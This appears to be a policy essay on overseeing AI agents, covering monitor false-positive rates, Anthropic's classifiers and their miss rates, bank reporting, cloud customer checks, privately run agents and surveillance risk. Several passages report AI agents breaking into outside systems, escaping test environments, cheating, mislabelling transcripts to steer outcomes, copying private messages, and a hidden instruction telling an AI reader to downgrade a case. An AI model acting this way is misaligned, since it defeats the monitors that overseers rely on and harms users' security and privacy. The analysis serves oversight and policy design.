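The figures in this example are invented. A country's agents run 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it produces 95 correct flags and about 100,000 false positives. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all sessions correctly.

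The cause is the low base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. If each flag takes five minutes to examine, a day's flags would require about 1,040 employees working eight hours each. Those employees would also be reading 100,000 harmless sessions a day, some as private as the translator's.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
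|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false positives | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| One monitor, 0.01% false positives | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% monitor, then an independent second check | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1% monitor, then a second check that repeats half its false alarms | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

With a false positive rate of 0.01%, about a dozen people could examine the flags, although ten out of eleven flags would still be wrong. A second check on the flagged sessions achieves nearly the same result with a less precise monitor. If this check also catches 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, as in the table, about ten harmful sessions a day get through instead of five.

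This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose the monitor flags the translator's €3,000 tax payment because it is large, sudden and goes to a new account. Another model that reads the same request will probably flag it for the same reasons. If the second check repeats half of the monitor's false alarms, 50,000 remain, which is still too many for the staff to handle. The second check is more useful if it draws on different information, such as a call to the translator or the tax authority's list of its own bank accounts.

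Anthropic tested its two-stage classifier on 10,000 actions from its own staff. The quick first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the longer reasoning in the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Both stages read the same input, so the drop in wrongly blocked actions came from more careful reasoning, not new facts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

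The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is more certain, but it applies to single actions. If a session contains 200 such actions and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one false block is about 55%. In Claude Code, a false block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, but the same error rate would be intolerable if each false positive froze somebody's bank account.

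A mediocre monitor is much more useful when the misconduct it looks for is more common. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of Anthropic's research agents for the company and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest transcripts would add only about 16 false alarms to those 39. A regulator therefore has a practical reason, as well as a privacy reason, to monitor a small group of risky agents rather than everyone's agents.

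### Monitoring figures from AI companies

Automated monitors and the people they replace both make many mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. In an experiment the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

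This supports the suspicion that requiring human approval is a weak safeguard by itself. The exact gap is less certain, because the testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than engineers working on their own code, and because Anthropic has a commercial interest in users accepting the monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

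Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases and suggested improvements, after which the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against recent Claude models with the monitor on. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with the monitor off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable test, in which the monitor missed 81% of dangerous actions across 128 server-maintenance scenarios. A secondhand summary is weak evidence, but error rates clearly depend on the cases a tester chooses.

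AI can also search old records for rare incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases like the four in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are not evidence of wrongdoing. It passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. People would have needed about 767,000 hours to review them at five minutes each. Claude found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts it reviewed. Finding known cases again is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search could have missed.

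Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents at the time. Its cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the steps in each, but the company leaves them off during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much legitimate work. The Claude Code classifier would have blocked 66% of the agent's actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. Anthropic suspects the 7% figure is related to an instruction to allow authorised security exercises. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed one of the three incidents. Models' written reasoning helps monitors but is not fully reliable.

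These incidents came to light slowly. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that one from April 2026 went undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact. The company has since introduced a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

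A regulator should ask companies what share of their agents' activity the monitors cover, as well as how often the monitors err, because an error rate doesn't account for activity that was never monitored. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had conversations without the bioweapon filters until April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flagged conversations, so none reached a reviewer.

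### Suspicious-activity reports by American banks

American banks have been reporting customers to the government for decades, and their experience shows what a national system of automated flags might produce. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a customer's transactions may involve crime. Typically, the bank's software flags an unusual pattern, an employee investigates, and the bank decides whether to file. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

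FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, many of them from businesses other than banks. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for calendar year 2025, about 2.2 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions.

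Investigators can search the reports without a warrant, partly because of a Supreme Court ruling about bank records. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches in the fiscal year. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a report, cash reports included. Investigators seem to use the reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect.

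The share of reports that lead to anything is harder to establish. FinCEN's figures for five kinds of FBI investigation, from terrorism to public corruption, add up to about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year involving people under investigation, or about 0.4% of the total. The share of useful reports is probably higher, because other agencies use them too and a report may become valuable years later. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users who search the data called it valuable for detecting or deterring crime, although people who find the data useful may have been more likely to respond.

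Pooling reports also reveals patterns that no single bank could detect. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling and found that money services businesses had filed about 97% of them. The number of reports fell by 62% in 2025, which could mean that smuggling declined or that smugglers had learned to avoid attention.

The estimated $61 billion a year spent on financial-crime compliance in the US and Canada covers identity checks, staff and software as well as reporting, so the cost of one report is unclear. But banks have a fairly clear incentive to report customers when in doubt, because a bank may face a large fine for failing to report a criminal and has little to lose by reporting an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the fiscal year, including one on TD Bank. If the law penalised deployers in the same way, the firm behind the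 translator's app would have the same incentive to report her.

Two smaller programmes work with far fewer people's records. In one, investigators ask financial institutions whether they hold accounts for particular suspects. They made 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses. In the other, FinCEN helps victims of online fraud stop stolen money before it disappears. It helped freeze $182.2 million after 392 referrals, and $95.5 million of that went back to victims. A regulator of agents could copy both by asking deployers about specific agents and acting quickly on complaints. These methods would miss crimes that nobody suspects or reports, but they would not require keeping files on millions of customers.

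### AI inside a regulator

Regulators already use AI to decide what to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes how the SEC uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, and how the Environmental Protection Agency is experimenting with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. An earlier study for the Conference, a federal body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures, found 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies in 2020. A survey two years later found more than 1,200, though this included planned uses. Karanicolas thinks such counts are probably incomplete.

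One obvious use of software in overseeing agents is sorting reports. If the tax authority received 5,000 complaints in a week, software could find the 600 that concern home-office costs and the same version of the translator's app. An official could read a few of these and call the deployer. A sorting error does limited harm if officials eventually read every complaint, but it does more if they never read the ones ranked last.

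Software could also test agents. The authority could invent 1,000 taxpayers, have the app prepare their returns and compare them with the correct returns. It could repeat the test after every update without using a real person's data. A deployer that recognised the test accounts might give them special treatment, so the authority would have to make them varied and realistic.

Comparing logs with filings takes less intelligence but could catch omissions that a hash chain cannot. If the app's log shows 41,000 returns and the authority has received 41,900 with the app's identifier, either the log is missing 900 entries or someone is using a stolen credential. The comparison needs only a reference number for each return. Officials would open individual returns only to explain the difference.

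The regulator could also use AI to answer firms' questions, such as which payments count towards a spending cap. Small firms without lawyers would benefit most, especially if they already use automated compliance. But a wrong answer could mislead every firm that asks, and the regulator would have to decide whether it can still fine a firm that relied on that answer. The regulator could have a lawyer approve the first answer to each new question and then publish it.

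Many regulators lack the people to set up such systems and question their results. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical staff, and argue that regulators' usual periodic checks do not equip them to follow agents or intervene in their actions. Even a rich AI company can run short of people. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026, flaws in its training environments were outpacing its ability to fix them, partly because a person had to rule on each automated flag. It froze changes to those environments for about a month. In a separate effort, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, a number that a data protection office would rarely have available.

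Training helps with part of the problem. FinCEN trained 15,300 users of its data in a year, but judging whether a classifier works is harder to learn than searching a database. A regulator without that expertise would have to buy its AI, possibly from a company it supervises. If the deployer's monitor and the regulator's monitor use the same underlying model, they may miss the same breaches.

### When the regulator's software is wrong

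Officials may defer to software because they have no time to disagree with it. Karanicolas considers it insufficient to put a person in the process, because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, testers paid less attention as the requests accumulated. People can also distrust software too much. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on its training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. An official who receives ten false flags for every correct one might well develop the same habit.

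Automation also repeats an error much faster than a person could. An inspector who misunderstands the rule on home-office costs might send 50 mistaken letters before a colleague notices, while software with the same error could send 100,000 in a night. Software that worked well when the agency introduced it may also become less accurate as tax rules and people's habits change. If it was trained on past investigations, it might keep sending inspectors to the kinds of people they used to investigate and overlook everyone else.

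The people a regulator investigates could manipulate its software too. A deployer might hide an instruction in an incident report telling any AI reader to mark the case as minor. The software could also go wrong without outside interference. In simulations by Anthropic, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. These were experiments, not real incidents, but an agency that lets an AI system close cases would give it this kind of opportunity.

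Karanicolas recommends that agencies track where they use AI, audit the systems they have tried, publish their risk assessments and retire systems that perform badly. Canada has required a risk assessment for automated government decisions since 2019, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. But Karanicolas warns that risk assessment works better for predictable harms across a population than for harm to one individual. A system that wrongly freezes one account in 10,000 may look excellent in an annual report even though it could leave the translator unable to pay her rent.

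It is hard to measure how many breaches a monitor misses. In the invented example, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate misses five harmful sessions among about 9.9 million that it does not flag. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have roughly a 1-in-200 chance of finding any of the five. A more practical test is to insert known harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches, much as Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands. This could also show whether the officials behind the monitor are still paying attention. The results would be too favourable if the planted cases were easier to recognise than real ones, so somebody other than the monitor's supplier should write them.

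A person under suspicion also needs an explanation. Bank reporting is a poor model here because US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report on her. Secrecy makes sense while investigators are following a money launderer, but it prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake. Agencies also worry that people who know the rules will evade them. Karanicolas would have agencies withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and that harm would outweigh the public interest. Under that test, an agency might keep the exact threshold secret but would struggle to justify hiding why it had frozen a particular account.

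The translator needs to know which payment caused the problem and which rule the agency thinks she broke, so that she can produce the invoice or show that somebody had hijacked her agent. Telling her only that the system gave her a score of 0.9 would not help. An official who did not rely on the same score should then decide her case before the rent or the tax falls due. If the software cannot supply the facts for such an explanation, the agency can use it to choose which cases to examine, but not to freeze anyone's account.

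## Where oversight can be applied, and agents run privately

The deployer is the obvious place to run a monitor because it handles every step of an agent's work. A regulator could also impose duties on the cloud company that rents out the computers, the service providers an agent deals with, or the makers and owners of the devices people use at home. The choice determines which agents a rule covers and how much of people's private lives someone has to look at to enforce it.

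### Four places to enforce a rule

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it misses | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions, actions and results for all its users | A single action, one user's agent or a whole product | People who run an agent themselves | Very, if it keeps full logs, which contain users' reasons as well as their actions |
| Cloud company | Who is paying, and how many chips they rent for how long | A customer's entire use of its computers, but not one payment | Small customers, and anyone with their own hardware | Slightly, if it uses only billing records, but extremely if it inspects what customers run |
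| Service provider | Requests to its own service, and an identifier if the agent carries one | Its own transactions, such as a transfer or a filing | Agents that never use the service or that pass for people | Fairly little, unless it demands proof of identity for minor requests |
| User's own device | Potentially everything on it | Any program | Devices without the inspection software | More than any of the others, because it exposes files and messages unrelated to agents |

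The translator's bank is well placed to enforce a €500 cap, while the deployer is best placed to correct an agent that misreads the rule on home-office costs. A cloud company could do neither, but it might notice one customer running ten thousand agents. Even the deployer sees only part of an agent that a user builds from several firms' systems. Chan and colleagues point out that each system may be too minor to justify monitoring by itself, even if the combined agent does justify it.

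### How Anthropic came to disable two models for everyone

A government that wants to act quickly will usually go to the deployer, but the result can be much broader than it intended. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad.

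The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after a government approval on 26 June.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic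 had an obvious interest in showing the danger was small, and its account does not cover what else the government knew.

It is also unclear whether the government had the legal power to issue the order. Export law can treat sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner in the United States as an export, but Tech Policy Press notes that it is debatable whether this applies to using an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

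A narrower response would have required Anthropic to know its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). But a company would have to check everyone to identify its foreign users, so Americans would have to prove their citizenship too. If the translator's deployer did the same, it might hold a copy of her passport alongside her bank statements and the clinic bill. The checks would make a future order less disruptive, but companies would have to collect sensitive data from millions of people whom the order did not concern.

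### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) works out how the US government could require something similar of companies that rent out computing power for AI, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. Egan and Heim focused on the training of the most advanced models and explicitly left the large-scale running of finished models for later work.

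Under their proposal, the cloud company would use the chip-hours it already records for billing to estimate how many operations a customer's job involves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but is busy 40% of the time. The total is about 10²⁴ operations. If that total exceeded the government's threshold, the company would verify the customer's identity, keep records and report any customer matching a profile that the government considered high-risk. The government could then require the company to refuse service.

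Egan and Heim prefer this to a blanket ban on cloud access to advanced chips for users in China. A cloud company can cut off rented computing power at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. They also argue that the checks need not sacrifice privacy, since the company already has the usage figures. This is fairly convincing for a few customers training enormous models, but less so for agents, because someone who rents one chip for an hour a day uses 1/24,000 as much computing power as the customer in the example. A threshold low enough to include that person would also include many people renting chips for other purposes.

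Chan and colleagues propose customer checks for large deployments of agents. A cloud company that noticed such a deployment could ask the customer for proof that its agents carry identifiers or keep logs. But billing records do not show whether 1,000 busy chips are running agents, forecasting the weather or making a film. If the company inspected the jobs to find out, it could learn sensitive things about the customer's own users. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of cloud companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

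Egan and Heim mention that the checks could also hinder an AI system that tried to rent computing power itself, for instance to run copies of itself. It would be harder for the system to use a cloud company that dealt only with verified people and legal entities, unless it had stolen somebody's account.

American law has adopted only part of this. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the document. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology such as advanced chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It was still before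 Congress in late July, when Freshfields discussed it in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

In November the department acted without the bill. Its interim rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip suppliers should obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) states that data centres already providing such access have 90 days from the rule's effective date,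 19 November, to obtain a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The rule therefore affects large foreign companies and the data centres that serve them, but hardly affects someone who rents one chip to run a private agent. It covers companies from 22 countries and exempts systems that recommend products or content, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

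The rule may not survive unchanged. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and it had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to restrict remote access. An opponent could use that in court to argue that the department lacked the authority to issue the rule.

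### Service providers that admit only approved agents

Service providers can enforce a rule without knowing where an agent runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. A privately run agent requesting a transfer would then face the same check as the translator's app, and nobody would need to inspect the user's computer.

The approach depends partly on convenience. An agent can sometimes work without a credential by using a website as a person would, but an interface designed for agents is usually faster and more reliable. Chan and colleagues therefore expect many users to choose it, even if it comes with conditions. A fraudster may not, so a bank would still need the defences it uses against human thieves.

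Each service provider also decides for itself which deployers to accept. If the translator's bank accepts one list of deployers, the tax authority another and her pharmacy a third, she may need three agents to do what one could do before. A common list would solve that problem but give whoever kept it a great deal of power.

### OpenClaw and other agents on private machines

Some agents have no deployer in the usual sense. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It supplies the tools and memory, and the user connects it to a model. If the model runs on an AI company's servers, the company still sees the text that OpenClaw sends. If the user downloads a model and runs it herself, no deployer can see any of what the agent does.

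Running an agent privately would let the translator have her tax return prepared without sending her bank statements to anyone, and keep using the same agent if a company withdrew its product. But nobody would be watching for faults. China's national vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. That count partly reflects how closely people have examined a popular program, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than its rivals. Another Chinese agency found many counterfeit add-ons that contained malicious software. If the translator installed a fake tax add-on, it could copy her bank login without any deployer noticing.

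It is hard to establish how many people use such agents because they need not register with anyone. Xinhua's report offers some evidence that businesses use them. Tuya Smart, a Chinese cloud platform company, says it has given all its staff "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw. A co-founder of the cybersecurity firm AsiaInfo expects such agents to become the next generation of operating systems, though his company sells protection for them.

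The evidence on ability is somewhat better. In 2024 Chan and colleagues could assume that deployers would cover a substantial share of agents, because the most capable models were available only through deployers. Anthropic's tests after the June order suggest that the advantage of such models is limited for at least some tasks. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases its models for download, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same exploit demonstration. But this was fairly routine security work, and Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 is far better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

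Hardware is still an obstacle to running agents privately. The original Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which would take up about 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Anyone who wants to run a model of that size must buy expensive equipment or rent it from a cloud company, which can see the rental. Smaller models run on a good home computer but make more mistakes over long tasks. This difference may not last. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) notes that nobody can recall a model's weights once they have left the provider's control. Governments therefore can't undo a release that turns out to be dangerous.

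Firms can restore oversight of some of these agents. Liang Hongwei, an expert at Alibaba Cloud, told Xinhua that letting employees run unregulated OpenClaw at work is risky, and recommended running it in the cloud. His employer sells cloud computing, but the advice is sensible for companies, which have a legitimate interest in what happens to their data. A rule requiring people to do the same at home would be much harder to justify.

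### What it would take to close the gap

To make sure that nobody was running an unregistered agent, a government would have to know what was running on every computer that could run one. Monitoring internet traffic would not be enough, because an agent can do much of its work offline. Each device would need software that examined its programs and files and reported what it found. Owners could not be allowed to remove this software, or the people the government most wanted to monitor would do so. An agent is an ordinary program working on ordinary documents, so the software would have to look at those documents to judge what the agent was doing.

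Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 50 million computers and 5,000 of them run a harmful private agent. If the government inspected every computer, it would inspect 10,000 for each harmful agent, and nearly all of the owners would have done nothing wrong. China's November notice on phones and other devices stops well short of this, since it doesn't require anyone to search what owners put on them.

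Some US states have adopted "right to compute" laws that would make such inspection harder to introduce. Montana passed the first in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. A state law requiring inspection software on every home computer would probably fail that test, since the state could protect bank accounts by regulating banks instead. The act also regulates some uses of AI, requiring anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

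These laws protect less than their name suggests. A state cannot use one to block a valid federal law, including export controls. They also restrict only governments, so although the translator would have a right to run her home-made agent, her bank, her pharmacy and perhaps her tax authority's contractors could still refuse to deal with it.

Governments have other options that leave private computers alone, such as requiring identifiers only for dangerous services. Chan and colleagues give the example of scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. A laboratory that makes DNA to order could insist on a verified human customer no matter which agent placed the order, while a bookshop would have no such duty. Federico Fusco, a scholar at Alfaisal University whose work Biometric Update describes, proposes a similar approach for models, with extra duties only where a model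 has serious hacking ability and exposure is foreseeable.

They could also make the systems that agents reach harder to attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used exposed login credentials, which would have been just as useful to a human thief. A bank that delays any large payment to a new recipient by a day protects the translator whether the payment was requested by a person, an approved agent or an unknown program. No one has to identify the agent or read its log. The disadvantage is that honest customers have to wait too.

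Otherwise a government can accept partial monitoring. How much this matters depends on where the harmful agents are. Suppose deployers run 90% of agents and their monitors catch 95% of the harmful ones. If 100 harmful agents are spread evenly, the monitors catch about 86. If 60 of the 100 are run privately by users who want to avoid the monitors, the monitors catch only 38. Partial monitoring therefore works much better against honest mistakes, like the one about home-office costs, than against deliberate crime. Combining monitoring by deployers, strict checks at a few dangerous services and better-protected systems seems more reasonable than inspecting everyone's devices.

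### Approved deployers as gatekeepers

If banks and other important services admitted only agents from approved deployers, those deployers would control agents' access to those services. The translator might object to her app's full logs, but she could not easily leave if every approved competitor kept them too. Chan and colleagues warn that approved deployers may adopt practices that harm users, either because a government demands it or because the companies have gained influence over their regulator. Their agents may also serve some people badly, such as speakers of a language with too few customers to be profitable. If most people depend on three or four deployers, a fault or government order at one of them affects a large part of the economy at once.

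Companies already decide who may use their most powerful tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing verify users, monitor them and can withdraw access. Biometric Update notes that each company sets its own criteria for trusting or suspending a user, with no independent oversight. That may be acceptable for specialised hacking tools, which few people need, but it would be a serious problem for access to a bank account.

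Chan and colleagues' main remedy is to let people get approval without going through a large deployer. The translator could use open-source software and a free certification service to put a valid identifier on an agent she runs herself, and the bank could judge it by the same standard as a commercial one. Chan and colleagues think such tools will need money and technical help to succeed. They would also start with voluntary standards, so everyone can learn where identifiers are useful before a law requires them.

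In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group, backed by 54 governments, to work on shared standards on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The ITU committee that will receive the group's specifications has increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year. At the committee's June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, which may help prevent rich countries' companies from writing the standard to suit themselves. But a standard cannot make a bank accept an independent agent. Senator Warner's draft would require the largest platforms to let customers use an agent of their choice, subject to registration.

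Chan and colleagues also propose letting people run an agent without an identifier, but taking its absence into account if the agent does harm. American health regulators may already reduce fines or audits for organisations that follow recognised standards for removing patients' identities from data. Under a similar rule for agents, two people whose agents, run at home, flood a shop with false orders might both have to compensate it, but the one who used an identifier and kept a log would pay a smaller penalty. Nobody would lose access to a service merely for choosing an unapproved agent. The incentive would be weak for users who have never heard of the rule, and weaker still for a fraudster who expects not to be traced.

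## How oversight of agents can become surveillance of people

Regulators who want to catch faulty or dangerous agents may have no wish to watch the public. Critics of monitoring argue that they could end up doing so anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. As people delegate more of their lives to agents, records of agents become records of people.
2. A few companies hold those records, so a state can obtain them cheaply.
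3. AI can read all of them, which removes a limit that the cost of human labour used to set.
4. Governments extend powers they obtained against grave harms to lesser ones.

If all four premises are true, a state could acquire the means of mass surveillance without ever deciding to. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 41%. Even that chance of a surveillance state would justify a lot of precautions.

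### From an agent's records to its user's life

If the translator uses her agent only for tax, its log covers a few weeks' work a year. If the agent also answers her email, orders her medicine and arranges visits to her sister, the log becomes a record of her daily life that she never chose to keep. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents replace people in many different activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users.

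Rob Leathern, who writes about technology and privacy, calls this a "verification paradox". The more an agent can do, the more closely someone has to monitor it, and the more of its user's life the monitoring covers. He argues that auditors would need to see the agent's memory and reasoning to check that nobody had manipulated it. The memory describes the translator's habits and relationships, including guesses she has never seen and might dispute.

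But the logs of many agents reveal little about anyone. Most of the agent tools that the AI Security Institute counted are for software development, and the log of an agent that repairs a company's website is mostly about the website. The translator's bank, phone company and pharmacy also already have records of much of her life, though these records are kept separately and don't include her reasons for what she does.

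A regulator can often do without the log, for instance by counting the faulty returns from each app. The first premise is therefore convincing for full logs of personal agents, but it doesn't apply to every record a regulator might want.

### Signal's warning about agents in phones

Agents' activities may be easier to monitor than people's because deployers are a central intermediary, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers might abuse this. Phone records give an idea of how much money an intermediary can save the police. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect with five cars cost $275 an hour, while getting the location of the suspect's phone from a phone company could cost as little as 4 cents an hour. Over 28 days, that is about $185,000 compared with $30.

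Agents may give companies access to messages they could not read before. Signal, a messaging service, encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. But an agent on either device may be able to read a message once the app has decrypted it for display.

In November 2026, Reuters investigated how Meta's Muse agent accesses Signal messages, working with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. A Meta employee had complained that Muse reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* describes the tests. On an Android phone, Muse took the text of Signal messages from notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility permissions to open Signal, captured the chats on screen and extracted the text. The tests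 did not reproduce this on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, and that the model had made up some of what its employees reported.

On 20 November Signal began blocking screenshots on phones by default to stop AI agents from reading messages. It called the protection "incomplete" and could not reliably offer it on Macs, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Signal is most worried about agents that Apple and Google build into their operating systems, and wants app developers to have a simple way to keep them out. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the block on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*.

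According to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, Udbhav Tiwari, who is in charge of strategy at Signal, warned in an interview with Politico that governments could ask technology companies for the data their agents collect. Governments would then not need to break encryption or put malicious software on anyone's phone. In his view, billions of devices constantly spying on their users would make Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures look like a joke.

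For now, that comparison goes too far. Snowden revealed programmes that the US National Security Agency was already using to collect data on a huge scale. The tests of Muse are good evidence that an agent can copy private messages, but they are not evidence that any government has obtained messages this way. Signal also competes with Meta for users.

Companies can also choose to keep less data. A deployer that keeps no logs has none to hand over, and an agent that runs entirely on the translator's phone does not have to send her messages anywhere. In a discussion of a ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's iMessage, Freedom of the Press Foundation adds that the people one writes to could always take screenshots and store them elsewhere. It sees this as an old problem of trust that AI makes worse. AI may make it much worse, because a friend usually has to decide to share a chat, while an agent can copy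 every chat without either person thinking about it, and the translator's sister might never learn that an agent had read her messages.

The second premise is therefore a reasonable forecast if agents keep sending what they read to a few large companies. Product design and the law can still change that.

### When software does the reading

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. Few states could afford that. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people each have an AI agent that produces a 3,000-word log every day, and that an official can read one log in ten minutes. Reading all the logs would take more than a million officials. An AI model priced at 10 cents per million tokens (word fragments) could read them for about $20,000 a day.

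Some officials already use software to read public posts. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) cites contractors who advertise that they can scan millions of posts and summarise them with AI. The US Department of Homeland Security has confirmed that it uses digital tools to analyse posts by people applying for visas or green cards. Brookings also mentions a report that officials were using AI to look for hostile remarks among Environmental Protection Agency staff, but the agency called the report "categorically false".

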